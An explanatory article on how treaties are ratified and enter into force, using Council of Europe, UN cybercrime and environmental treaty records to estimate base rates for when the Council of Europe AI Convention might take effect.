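# How quickly technology treaties are ratified and enter into force, and what their record implies for AI agreements

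## How a treaty enters into force and how its speed is measured

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. After governments negotiate and sign a treaty, they usually have no duty to carry out its terms until they ratify it, which is the act by which a state consents to be bound. Most treaties also take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. This can take weeks or decades, and some treaties never take effect. Past ratification times can therefore help estimate when an AI agreement, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), will start to bind governments.

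The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on how a treaty enters into force. Its own history illustrates the process. A conference in Vienna adopted it on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, and it entered into force more than ten years later, on 27 January 1980.

### From an adopted text to a treaty in force

Adoption settles a treaty's wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that took part in drafting must agree to the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting are enough unless they choose another rule. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, adopts treaties through its Committee of Ministers, which is made up of governments' representatives. Once a treaty is adopted, its procedural clauses apply, such as those on how to sign and ratify, but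 no state is yet bound by its substance.

The treaty then opens for signature, often months later. The AI Convention was adopted on 17 May 2024 and opened on 5 September 2024 (EU Monitor). Some treaties, including most UN human rights treaties, stay open for signature indefinitely, while others close on a fixed date. Few may sign on the first day. When a treaty on recovering criminal assets opened in 2026, eight countries and the European Union signed it that day (Council of Europe, 2026).

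Signature is usually "simple signature", which is subject to later ratification. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs in this way indicates that it intends to seek approval at home but takes on no positive obligations under the treaty, so it need not yet pass the laws or file the reports that the treaty calls for. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States and Israel did with the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The duty also applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, so long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". A few treaties allow definitive signature, which binds a state at once, but this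 is rare outside agreements between two states.

After signing a treaty, a government seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, usually from a parliament, and changes domestic law if the treaty requires it. There is generally no deadline for ratification. The Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009) confirms that a state may ratify the Council's own treaties on the day it signs them or at any time afterward.

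After parliament votes to approve a treaty, the government must still deposit a signed instrument of ratification with the depositary, the body that keeps the treaty's official record. The date of deposit counts as the date of ratification, though news reports often confuse the two steps. For the AI Convention, the European Parliament passed its consent resolution on 11 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU's member governments decided to conclude the treaty on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and only this last step expressed the EU's consent internationally.

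A treaty can take effect only after states have deposited the number or kind of ratifications specified in its entry condition. A 1956 convention against slavery required two ratifications, while the Rome Statute required sixty. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention by default requires every negotiating state to consent.

Once the condition is met, there is normally a waiting period before the treaty enters into force. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) puts the usual wait at between thirty days and twelve months, which leaves time for domestic legislation and for the depositary to notify everyone. The wait was 120 days for the High Seas Treaty, a recent agreement on marine life in international waters. Governments adopted it on 19 June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks and opened it for signature on 20 September. Palau was the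 first to ratify, on 22 January 2024, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025). The sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, and the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026.

### Whom the treaty binds

A treaty that enters into force binds only the states that have consented to it. Anthony Aust, in *Entry into force*, a chapter of his textbook on treaty law, calls the belief that it also binds other states a common misconception, "even among diplomats". He writes that a treaty is much closer to a contract than to a national law. Customary international law may separately impose the same duties on a state outside the treaty. If a state ratifies after the treaty is in force, its obligations begin on a separate date, which in Council of Europe treaties is usually three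 months after it deposits its instrument of ratification.

A "party" is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, but the word is often used more loosely. UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) described Morocco and Sierra Leone as the 60th and 61st parties to the High Seas Treaty four months before the treaty entered into force. This looser usage is harmless in a news story, but it can put a wrong date into a dataset.

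States that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Many treaties open for accession the day after they close for signature. Others, especially disarmament treaties, allow accession only once they are in force. If an instrument of accession arrives before then, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, holds it and does not count it toward the total needed for entry into force.

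Some states apply a treaty before they are legally party to it. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits this provisional application where the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree, and a state can normally end it by giving notice. The practice is uncommon: a 2005 book by Albane Geslin, which the United Nations cited in a collection of its practice, put the share at 3 per cent of treaties registered since 1945. Commodity agreements are the main exception. Of six successive cocoa agreements since 1972, five had never definitively entered into force by 2003, and governments had worked under provisional arrangements instead. A dataset with only formal dates would make those five agreements look like failures.

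International organisations can also be parties if the treaty admits them. The usual wording refers to "regional economic integration organizations", which in practice mainly means the EU. The EU can bind its members internationally in areas where they have transferred their powers to its common institutions. Where the EU and its member states share the powers that a treaty touches, both may join, and drafters commonly add that the organisation's ratification does not count in addition to its members'. In a note in EcoNews' *Historic Milestone for Global Ocean Protection* (2025), the High Seas Alliance, a campaign group, explains that its tally of ratifications differed from the UN's total because the EU had ratified but did not count towards the sixty required.

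### Three clocks, and a count of who joined

Claims about how quickly a treaty entered into force often omit the starting date. The High Seas Treaty took about 31 months to enter into force if counted from adoption, which includes the pause before it opened for signature, or about 28 months if counted from that opening. Both figures describe the treaty as a whole and depend only on the states that ratified early enough to meet the condition for entry into force.

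Ratification lag is the time between when a state signs a treaty and when that state ratifies it. It measures how long a particular government, or a typical one, takes to act on its signature.

Uptake is a separate outcome. It covers how many of the eligible states become parties and whether the most important ones do. A treaty can enter into force within a year without including any of the countries whose conduct it was meant to change.

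A hypothetical treaty on a hazardous technology is open to ten states. Negotiators adopt it on 1 January 2030, and all ten states sign on 1 July 2030, the day it opens for signature. It enters into force three months after the third ratification. Two states ratify six months after signing and a third after nine months, so the treaty enters into force on 1 July 2031. Four more states ratify four, six, eight and ten years after signing. The other three, the technology's main producers, have still not ratified on 1 January 2041.

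| Measure | Result on 1 January 2041 |
|---|---|
| Adoption to entry into force | 18 months |
| Opening for signature to entry into force | 12 months |
| Ratification lag of the median signatory | 7 years |
| Uptake | 7 of 10 states, none of them a main producer |

This treaty took one year by one measure, but the typical signatory took seven.

Ratification lag is measured from the date a state signs, so a government that waits nine years to sign and ratifies a month later has a lag of one month. A state that signs and ratifies on the same day has a lag of zero, and one that accedes has no lag because it has no signature to measure from. The time from the treaty's opening for signature to each country's consent is often a better way to compare how soon countries joined.

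### Base rates and unfinished cases

A forecaster who knows little about a new treaty can start from past ones. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable form the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred among them. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. *The high seas biodiversity treaty* (2025), from the Paris research institute IDDRI, reported that recent environmental agreements had taken four years on average to go from signature to entry into force, and ocean agreements twice as long. Someone forecasting the High Seas Treaty in 2023 could have defended either four years or eight, but it took a little over two.

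Averages of this kind also leave out treaties that have not yet entered into force, because their full waiting times are unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. The three producers in the invented example are censored at ten and a half years. When the High Seas Treaty entered into force, dozens of its signatories were censored because they had not yet ratified it. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026) counted 145 signatories and 83 parties that day.

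Leaving out treaties that have not yet entered into force makes ratification look faster than it is, because the omitted treaties are the slow ones. For example, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took about 10.7 years from opening to entry into force. A companion convention of 1986, which covers treaties made by international organisations, was still not in force about 17 years later, when the United Nations published its handbook on final clauses in 2003. An analyst that year who averaged only the finished cases would have reported 10.7 years for the pair. The true average was at least about 14 years, with no known upper limit.

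The distortion is worst for recent treaties. A treaty that opened three years ago and is already in force must have taken less than three years, and any slower treaty of the same age is missing from the average. The invented example shows the same effect among states. On the day that treaty enters into force, the average lag of the states that have ratified is seven months. By January 2041 the average is four years and three months, only because slower states have since ratified. Even that figure is too low, because it omits the three producers, which have not ratified.

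A better method keeps the unfinished cases in the count for as long as anyone has observed them. For each year after opening, the analyst takes the treaties that were still waiting when the year began and that someone observed throughout it, and works out what share entered into force during it. Multiplying together the shares that did not gives the proportion expected to be still waiting:

$$S(t)=\prod_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

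Here *n* is the number of treaties still waiting at the start of year *i* and *d* is the number that entered into force during it. If a tenth of the waiting treaties enter into force in the first year and a fifth of those remaining do so in each of the next two, then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, are still waiting after three years. A treaty that opened for signature eighteen months ago and is still waiting counts towards the first year's share and then leaves the calculation, so the method doesn't require a guess about whether or when it will enter into force. The method assumes that recent treaties will behave like older ones, which may not hold where politics has changed.

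Counting every treaty that is not yet in force as a failure overstates the failure rate. The Vienna Convention was still not in force in the summer of 1979, ten years after it opened for signature, but it entered into force the following January.

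## The record of Council of Europe treaties

Between January 2001 and October 2018, the Council of Europe opened 46 treaties for signature, numbered 178 to 223 in its treaty series. They are an obvious first reference class for the AI Convention (number 225) because the same organisation drafted them and mostly the same governments decide whether to ratify them. By the end of 2025, all 46 had been open for more than seven years.

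### How long the 46 treaties took

The Council of Europe's published summary of each treaty gives the dates it opened for signature and entered into force. The table groups the 46 treaties by the time between those dates.

| Time from opening to entry into force | Treaties | Treaty numbers | Cumulative share in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 3 | 179, 204, 220 | 7% |
| 1 to 2 years | 8 | 187, 188, 191, 208, 209, 212, 217, 218 | 24% |
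| 2 to 3 years | 15 | 178, 181, 182, 185, 192, 193, 195, 196, 197, 198, 200, 201, 202, 207, 216 | 57% |
| 3 to 4 years | 3 | 189, 206, 210 | 63% |
| 4 to 5 years | 6 | 186, 211, 214, 215, 219, 221 | 76% |
| 5 to 10 years | 5 | 183, 194, 199, 203, 213 | 87% |
| Over 10 years | 2 | 184, 205 | 91% |
| Not in force at the end of 2025 | 4 | 180, 190, 222, 223 | |

The median time from opening to entry into force is 2.85 years, counting the four treaties that have not entered into force as slower than the rest. Thirteen treaties, or 28 per cent, were in force within two and a quarter years of opening, the age the AI Convention reached in early December 2026. Twenty-six were in force within three years and 35 within five.

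Leaving out the unfinished treaties would lower the median only slightly, to 2.7 years, because there are few of them. The mean for the 42 finished treaties is 3.6 years, but it is a worse guide than the median because a few very slow cases pull it up. A convention on public access to official documents took eleven and a half years, and a protocol on preserving television productions took more than twelve.

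The chance of entering into force varied from year to year. Of the treaties still waiting when each year began, 7 per cent entered into force during the first year, 19 per cent during the second and 43 per cent (15 of 35) during the third. The share then fell to 15 per cent (three of 20) in the fourth year and rose to 35 per cent (six of 17) in the fifth. The fourth-year dip may be chance, since so few treaties were involved, but the third-year rise is less likely to be. It probably reflects the time parliaments need to pass the necessary laws, plus the usual three-month wait after the last required ratification.

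A treaty that does not enter into force early may still do so within a few years. Of the 46 treaties, 33 were not yet in force after two and a quarter years. Thirteen of those entered into force in the next nine months, and 22 of the 33 in all did so within five years.

### Major conventions and minor protocols

The median counts all 46 treaties equally, though they differ greatly in importance. The less important ones don't always enter into force faster. A treaty banning the death penalty in all circumstances took 14 months, while one that only opened an existing convention on landscapes to countries outside Europe took almost five years.

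Twenty-five of the treaties are protocols, which add to or amend an earlier treaty. The other 21 are standalone conventions, like the AI Convention.

| | 21 conventions | 25 protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to entry into force | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| In force within 2.25 years | 14% | 40% |
| In force within 3 years | 62% | 52% |
| In force within 5 years | 81% | 72% |

The medians are close, but the shares that entered into force early differ widely. Only three conventions did so within two and a quarter years. Two of them, on film co-production and on safety at football matches, updated older conventions on the same subjects. The third, on preventing terrorism, took just over two years. The 28 per cent figure comes mostly from protocols, so the 14 per cent figure is a closer comparison for a new, free-standing convention, though three cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

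Protocols are among both the fastest and the slowest treaties to enter into force. The fastest, Protocol 14bis to the European Convention on Human Rights, took four months in 2009. It was a stopgap that let willing states use two parts of Protocol 14, an earlier reform of the European Court of Human Rights that had been waiting to enter into force since 2004. Protocol 14 itself took six years.

Three of the four unfinished treaties are protocols that amend an older treaty. Two of them need ratification by every party to the older treaty. The third, Convention 108+, is the 2018 update to the data protection convention and has needed 38 ratifications since October 2023. These requirements partly explain the protocols' long waits. The fourth treaty, CETS 180, needs only five ratifications.

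The choice of starting year also affects the results. The 30 treaties that the Council opened just before this group, between November 1992 and November 2000, were slower, with a median of 3.4 years. Two of the 30 were in force within two and a quarter years, ten within three years and 20 within five. Five had still not entered into force by the end of 2025, even though two of them, both on environmental damage, need only three ratifications and a third, on social security, needs only two. The two groups together contain 76 treaties, with a median of about 3.1 years. Of these, 20 per cent were in force within two and a quarter years, compared with 28 per cent of the later group alone.

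Whichever years the class covers, its dates measure how quickly treaties moved, not how many states joined them. The dates also do not show why one treaty moved faster than another. The histories of individual treaties are more useful for that.

### Treaties on new technologies

Ten Council of Europe treaties deal with technologies that were new or changing quickly when governments drafted them. Five belong to the group of 46, and the other five are older or newer.

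| Treaty | Opened | Entered into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (108) | January 1981 | October 1985 | 4.7 years |
| Transfrontier television (132) | May 1989 | May 1993 | 4.0 years |
| Biomedicine (164) | April 1997 | December 1999 | 2.7 years |
| Human cloning (168) | January 1998 | March 2001 | 3.1 years |
| Conditional access (178) | January 2001 | July 2003 | 2.4 years |
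| Information society services (180) | October 2001 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | Over 24 years |
| Cybercrime (185) | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2.6 years |
| Online racism and xenophobia (189) | January 2003 | March 2006 | 3.1 years |
| Genetic testing (203) | November 2008 | July 2018 | 9.6 years |
| Electronic evidence (224) | May 2022 | Not in force on 19 November 2026 | Over 4.5 years |

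None of the ten entered into force within two and a quarter years, and only three did within three years. Their median is about 3.6 years, about nine months longer than the median for the 46. Ten treaties are too few to establish that technology slows ratification, and a different selection would give a different result. For example, a protocol on biomedical research, opened for signature in 2005, took 2.6 years.

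The oldest of the ten, usually known as Convention 108, protects people when organisations process their personal data by computer. It took 4.7 years to enter into force, longer than two-thirds of the 46 later treaties. A 2001 protocol, which took 2.7 years to enter into force, required its parties to set up national supervisory authorities and limit transfers of data to countries without adequate protection. Despite its slow start, the convention became important, and the Council of Europe still describes it as the only legally binding treaty of global relevance in its field.

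The biomedicine treaties allow a closer comparison because they stem from the same convention. The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo in 1997, prohibits genetic discrimination. It permits genetic engineering only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of the person's descendants. It also provides for later protocols on particular subjects.

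After scientists had succeeded in cloning mammals, the Council opened the first protocol, a ban on cloning human beings, in January 1998, nine months after the main convention opened. The ban is short and allows no exceptions, but it lets each country define "human being" in its own law. Governments agreed on the text within months, but the ban did not bind any country until three years and two months after the protocol opened.

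Three more protocols to the same parent convention followed. The one on organ transplants took 4.3 years to enter into force, and the one on biomedical research took 2.6. The protocol on genetic testing, which opened in 2008, took almost ten. It was the first international agreement to cover genetic tests that people can obtain directly, and the Council noted at the time that companies might one day sell them. A forecaster who knew only the organisation and the general subject could not have predicted these differences in timing.

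Two treaties from 2001 were meant to extend European Union rules to the rest of Europe. One, the convention on conditional access, made it a crime to make or sell decoders and smart cards that unlock paid television, radio or online services without permission. It took 2.4 years to enter into force, the shortest time of the ten treaties.

The other was the Convention on Information and Legal Co-operation concerning "Information Society Services" (CETS 180). It would have had governments share their draft laws on online services through the Council of Europe, to keep rules across the continent from diverging. It needs five ratifications, including at least one from a state outside the European Economic Area (the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). More than 24 years after it opened for signature, it was still not in force.

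EU members already had a directive on sharing such drafts, so they stood to gain from the treaty only if other countries joined. This may be why it failed, but the conditional access convention also overlapped with an EU directive. Perhaps that convention fared better because paid television companies were losing money to piracy and had a clear interest in it, whereas no obvious group stood to benefit from an exchange of draft laws. The dates are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

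### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. It was the first international treaty on crimes committed through the internet and other computer networks. Its parties must criminalise certain acts, including computer fraud, child pornography offences and attacks on network security. They must also give investigators powers such as searching computer networks and intercepting data.

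The convention needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and entered into force on 1 July 2004, 31 months after it opened for signature. That was quick for a treaty that required so much new criminal law, but only about three months faster than the median for the 46 treaties.

The convention stands out for how long it kept growing. It had 69 parties in December 2023, according to the Cybil Portal, a database of projects that help countries improve their cyber security. They included every EU state except Ireland, which had signed in 2002 but had not yet ratified. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties on 2 June 2026. The convention gained about three parties a year over its first 22 years and more than five a year after that.

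The recent new parties are all from outside Europe, and all joined by accession. They include Benin, Ecuador, Fiji, New Zealand and Rwanda. The total of 82 parties includes Papua New Guinea, although it acceded on 6 May 2026 and was not bound until 1 September. In June, another 13 countries, including South Korea, Mexico and Kenya, held invitations to accede, most of them with an expiry date. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, half of the UN's member states were parties or signatories, or had been invited to accede, by the end of 2025.

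By 2004, the convention had taken an average time to enter into force and had a small, mostly European membership. Neither fact suggested that it would have 82 parties two decades later. Its growth is encouraging for any treaty with a slow start, but one success doesn't show how often such treaties grow.

The convention's protocols have been less successful. The First Additional Protocol, which requires states to criminalise racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems, opened in January 2003 and took just over three years to enter into force. Any party to the main convention may join, but in June 2026, 23 years after opening, the protocol had only 38 parties. Nine more states had signed without ratifying, including Canada, Italy and Switzerland. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, all parties to the main convention, had not signed.

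### The Second Protocol's wait for a fifth ratification

The Second Additional Protocol deals with electronic evidence. Police investigating a crime often need data that a company holds in another country, and the traditional method of requesting it through that country's government can be slow. Under the protocol, authorities could directly ask a foreign service provider to identify a subscriber, or a foreign registrar to identify who registered a domain name. It also provides for faster requests between governments, emergency assistance and joint investigations.

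The Committee of Ministers adopted the Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention in November 2021, and 22 states signed it on 12 May 2022, the day it opened for signature. By November 2025 it had 52 signatories. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, as the convention did. On 19 November 2026, the Council of Europe's page *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* still listed four.

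| State | Signed | Ratified | Ratification lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 12 May 2022 | 9 February 2023 | 9 months |
| Japan | 12 May 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 15 months |
| Hungary | 28 June 2023 | 5 February 2026 | 31 months |
| Costa Rica | 13 June 2022 | 15 April 2026 | 46 months |

The legal journal eucrim's list, *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, gives the dates of the first two ratifications. In August 2023 the protocol looked slightly ahead of schedule, with two of the five ratifications it needed after 15 months. Then no state ratified for two and a half years. Of the 22 states that signed on the first day, only Serbia and Japan had ratified by November 2026. The United States, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands were among the 20 that had not.

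The amount of legal work is probably one cause. Each state has to decide who may issue an order to a foreign company, which office must be notified of incoming orders, and who answers in an emergency. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces the declarations that Hungary and Costa Rica made on ratifying the *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Hungary made ten, with its parliament's authorisation. It requires every direct order for subscriber data to be issued or supervised by a prosecutor, a judicial authority or another independent supervisor. The foreign authority must also notify Hungary's prosecutor general whenever it sends one. Hungary gave other tasks to a police cooperation centre and its national data protection authority. Costa Rica took longer to ratify, although it assigned nearly all of these roles to its public prosecution service.

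CADE reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been changing their laws in line with the protocol since it opened for signature. If so, most of the delay comes from implementation, not from governments changing their minds about the treaty. But Serbia completed the whole process in nine months, and the Budapest Convention, which also required extensive legislation, received its five required ratifications in a little over two years. The legislative work may therefore explain why a typical state is slow, but it is a less convincing explanation for why so few of the 52 states were fast.

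EU states have also had to prepare for the EU's own "e-evidence" legislation, which lets authorities in one member state seek data from service providers in another. It was due to take effect on 18 August 2026, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* (2026). EU governments have been adapting their laws to this legislation and the protocol together. They compared progress on both at a meeting of CyberSPEX, a joint project of the Council of Europe and the EU that helps member states carry out the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX first meeting of the project steering committee and exchange with experts*. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX online workshop on the implementation of the Second Additional Protocol* summarises another event, where officials discussed which authorities to designate under each system. These governments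 have good reason to settle the EU rules first, because those rules are compulsory and have a deadline.

The EU's e-evidence rules can explain only part of the low ratification rate. Of the 52 signatories, 22 are EU members, and only one of them, Hungary, has ratified. But only three of the 30 signatories outside the EU, where the rules do not apply, have ratified, so something else must be holding back countries such as Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

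Concern about civil liberties may be another factor, because the protocol lets foreign authorities obtain personal data with less involvement from local courts. The European Parliament backed ratification by 436 votes to 168, with 35 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament approves ratification of second protocol to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*). At a consultation in June 2026, the third in 18 months, campaigners, companies and officials were still discussing judicial oversight, data protection and remedies for people whose data the authorities obtain (Council of Europe, *CyberSPEX*, 2026). This suggests that the safeguards were still in dispute after the protocol was signed, though it doesn't prove that the dispute has stopped any particular government from ratifying.

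The committee representing the convention's parties has been trying to speed up the protocol's entry into force. In November 2025 it made this a top priority for the next two years, according to the Council of Europe's *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (2025). The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that in June 2026 the committee urged all parties to ratify the protocol as soon as possible and approved standard forms for the new requests. It also warns that the main project funding the committee's work would run out of money by January 2027.

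The protocol has already taken longer than 31 of the 46 treaties took to enter into force. If a fifth state ratified in December 2026, the protocol would enter into force on 1 April 2027, after the usual three-month wait. That would be nearly five years after it opened for signature.

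## The record of United Nations and other global treaties

Global treaties are open to nearly 200 states and often need dozens of ratifications, while many Council of Europe treaties need only a handful. Global treaties tend to be slower to enter into force, but times vary widely. One took a month and another 17 years.

### Fifty-one environmental treaties

Mazzega, in *Environmental ratification moves* (2024), collected the dates on which states signed and ratified 51 environmental treaties dating from 1958 to 2018. Most come from the UN treaty collection's chapters on the environment and the law of the sea. He added five others, including the convention on trade in endangered species, and left out amendments to older treaties. The data run to 31 October 2023.

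| Interval | Cases | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption to the treaty's entry into force | 49 | 4.4 years | 4.7 years | 17.2 years |
| Adoption to a state's signature | 2,891 | 35 days | 1.4 years | 48.6 years |
| A state's signature to its ratification | 2,483 | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 40.4 years |
| Adoption to a state's ratification | 4,467 | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 54.6 years |

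The median treaty took 4.4 years to enter into force, compared with 2.85 years for the 46 Council of Europe treaties. The Council's figure starts from the opening for signature rather than adoption, but this can explain only a little of the gap, because half of the signatures in Mazzega's data came within 35 days of adoption. Two of the 51 treaties are missing from the first row, presumably because they were not yet in force, but counting them as slower than the rest would barely change the median.

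Delays vary more among individual states than among treaties. The mean time from signature to ratification is more than a year longer than the median, because a minority of states took decades. Mazzega found that the delays roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are very long. In a lognormal distribution with his median and mean, about a fifth of ratifications come less than 1.3 years after signature and another fifth come more than 5.3 years after.

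Some of the long delays in the last row are probably due to counting from the date a treaty was adopted. A country that became independent in 1991 and joined a 1958 treaty a year later is recorded as taking 34 years, though it could have joined only in the last of those years.

The figure of 2.7 years also excludes signatures that had not yet led to ratification. Mazzega's table has 2,891 signatures but only 2,483 intervals from signature to ratification, which suggests that 408 signatures, or 14 per cent, had not been followed by ratification. This reading is likely but not certain, because his text gives 2,483 as the total number of signatures. If ratification takes longer than the median in all 408 cases, the median rises to about 3.2 years, assuming the lognormal curve holds.

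Many states also joined without signing, either by acceding or by inheriting a treaty from a predecessor state. The data contain 1,984 more ratifications than intervals from signature to ratification, though some of this difference may be due to missing signature dates. For the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, for example, Mazzega found only the dates on which the treaty took effect for each state. A forecaster who followed only the signatories would still miss a large share of the eventual parties.

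Ratification times vary widely between treaties as well as between states. The median party to the Paris Agreement on climate change ratified it 328 days after adoption, while the median party to a convention on international rivers took 4,812 days, or about 13 years.

Mazzega also compared states by how quickly they ratified and how many treaties they joined. Northern and Western European countries were usually among the first to ratify. Most states, including the United States and Japan, had ratified fewer than half of the 51 treaties. Those two countries had been rather quick to ratify the treaties they did join, so their ratification lags alone would make them look like enthusiastic participants. Mazzega thinks it is mostly futile to look for a single reason why a state ratifies when it does, partly because governments disclose so little about their decisions.

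### Treaties on technology, crime and shared resources

Environmental treaties are only one possible reference class. The table below lists nine global treaties on technology, crime and shared resources, some of which also appear in Mazzega's data. Times are measured from the date each treaty opened for signature, as with the Council of Europe treaties.

| Treaty | Opened | Ratifications needed | In force | Time taken |
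|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting substances (Montreal Protocol) | September 1987 | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption | January 1989 | 1.3 years |
| Corruption | December 2003 | 30 | December 2005 | 2.0 years |
| High Seas Treaty | September 2023 | 60 | January 2026 | 2.3 years |
| Organised crime | December 2000 | 40 | September 2003 | 2.8 years |
| Genetically modified organisms (Cartagena Protocol) | May 2000 | 50 | September 2003 | 3.3 years |
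| Mercury (Minamata Convention) | October 2013 | 50 | August 2017 | 3.9 years |
| Electronic communications in contracts | January 2006 | 3 | March 2013 | 7.1 years |
| International watercourses | May 1997 | 35 | August 2014 | 17.2 years |
| Cybercrime | October 2025 | 40 | Not in force on 4 December 2026 | Over 1.1 years |

The eight finished treaties took a median of 3.1 years. Including the cybercrime convention will put the median between 2.8 and 3.3 years, depending on how long that convention takes. This is close to the Council of Europe's median, even though most of these treaties needed far more ratifications. But most of the nine are well known, and treaties that failed early are less likely to become well known, so global treaties as a whole are probably slower.

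The number of ratifications a treaty requires is a poor predictor of how quickly it enters into force in this group. The convention on electronic communications, which confirms that a contract is not invalid merely because the parties made it electronically, needed three ratifications and took seven years, while the High Seas Treaty needed 60 and took a third as long. Many countries already had rules similar to those in the electronic communications convention, often based on UN model laws, so they may have seen little to gain from joining it.

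Demanding obligations did not always cause delay either. The Montreal Protocol, the fastest of the nine treaties, required governments to cut the production and use of chemicals that industry relied on.

The organised crime convention allows a more controlled comparison because each of its three protocols needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The convention itself entered into force on 29 September 2003, according to the United Nations. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) counted the parties to the convention and its protocols.

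| Treaty | Opening to entry into force | Signatories | Parties in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime convention | 2.8 years | 147 | 192 |
| Protocol on human trafficking | 3.0 years | 117 | 182 |
| Protocol on migrant smuggling | 3.1 years | 112 | 152 |
| Protocol on firearms | 4.0 years | 52 | 123 |

The faster a treaty entered into force, the more parties it had two decades later. Four related treaties can't establish a general rule, and the Budapest Convention kept gaining parties after entering into force at an average pace. Still, the pattern suggests that fast entry into force can reflect how many governments want a treaty, not only how eager the first few are to ratify it.

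Some ratifications of the main convention also came late. Iran ratified it about 25 years after it opened, and in August 2026 the Netherlands objected to Iran's reservations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

### The High Seas Treaty and the watercourses convention

The High Seas Treaty lets its parties create protected areas in international waters. It also covers environmental impact assessments and the sharing of benefits from marine genetic resources.

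Governments have not joined the High Seas Treaty at a steady rate. According to IISD, it had 83 parties when it entered into force in January 2026, 22 more than when it passed its threshold of 60 ratifications four months earlier. The pace then slowed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* records 17 further ratifications and accessions between 27 January and 24 September 2026, seven of them in the last three days. The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) dates the hundredth party to 23 September, using "party" in the looser sense.

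One reason for the bursts may be the treaty's first conference, due in January 2027. Only parties will be able to vote there, and in September 2025 IDDRI predicted that this would bring a new wave of ratifications. Another may be the UN General Assembly, which brings national leaders to New York every September, a convenient time to hand over a ratification in public. Both explanations fit the dates, so it's hard to say how much the conference mattered.

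The prospect of a vote has not led every government to ratify. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, reported in late November that South Africa would probably miss the chance to vote at the conference. The treaty binds a state that ratifies now only after 30 days, so South Africa had little time left to ratify.

Several large maritime countries joined only after ratifications by sixty others had brought the treaty into force. The United Kingdom ratified in July 2026, and Germany, Canada and Australia in September, about three years after the treaty opened for signature.

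The Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses sets rules for sharing rivers that cross or form borders. The UN General Assembly adopted it in May 1997 by 103 votes to three, with Burundi, China and Turkey opposed. China and Turkey contain the headwaters of major rivers, and upstream countries stood to lose some of their freedom to build dams and divert water.

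Despite the support in the vote, only 16 states signed the UN Watercourses Convention during the three years it was open for signature. Article 36 requires 35 ratifications or accessions, so even if every signatory had ratified, at least 19 more states would have had to accede. The convention entered into force on 17 August 2014, after 17.2 years, the longest wait among the finished treaties in Mazzega's data. Few states hurried to join, perhaps because some had no shared rivers and others already had regional agreements.

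### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the newest treaty in the table, had 96 signatories but only three ratifications on 4 December 2026, thirteen months after it opened for signature. It enters into force 90 days after the 40th ratification.

The treaty began as a Russian project. Russia took part in preparing the Budapest Convention but never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russian officials presented their own draft at a forum for security services in 2016 and took a text to the UN in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly agreed to have a new convention drafted. A UN committee approved the text in August 2024, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December that year.

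The final text is narrower than Russia wanted. It requires countries to criminalise offences such as hacking, online fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It also requires them to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, including crimes committed offline. The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reports that the treaty is the first global framework for sharing such evidence.

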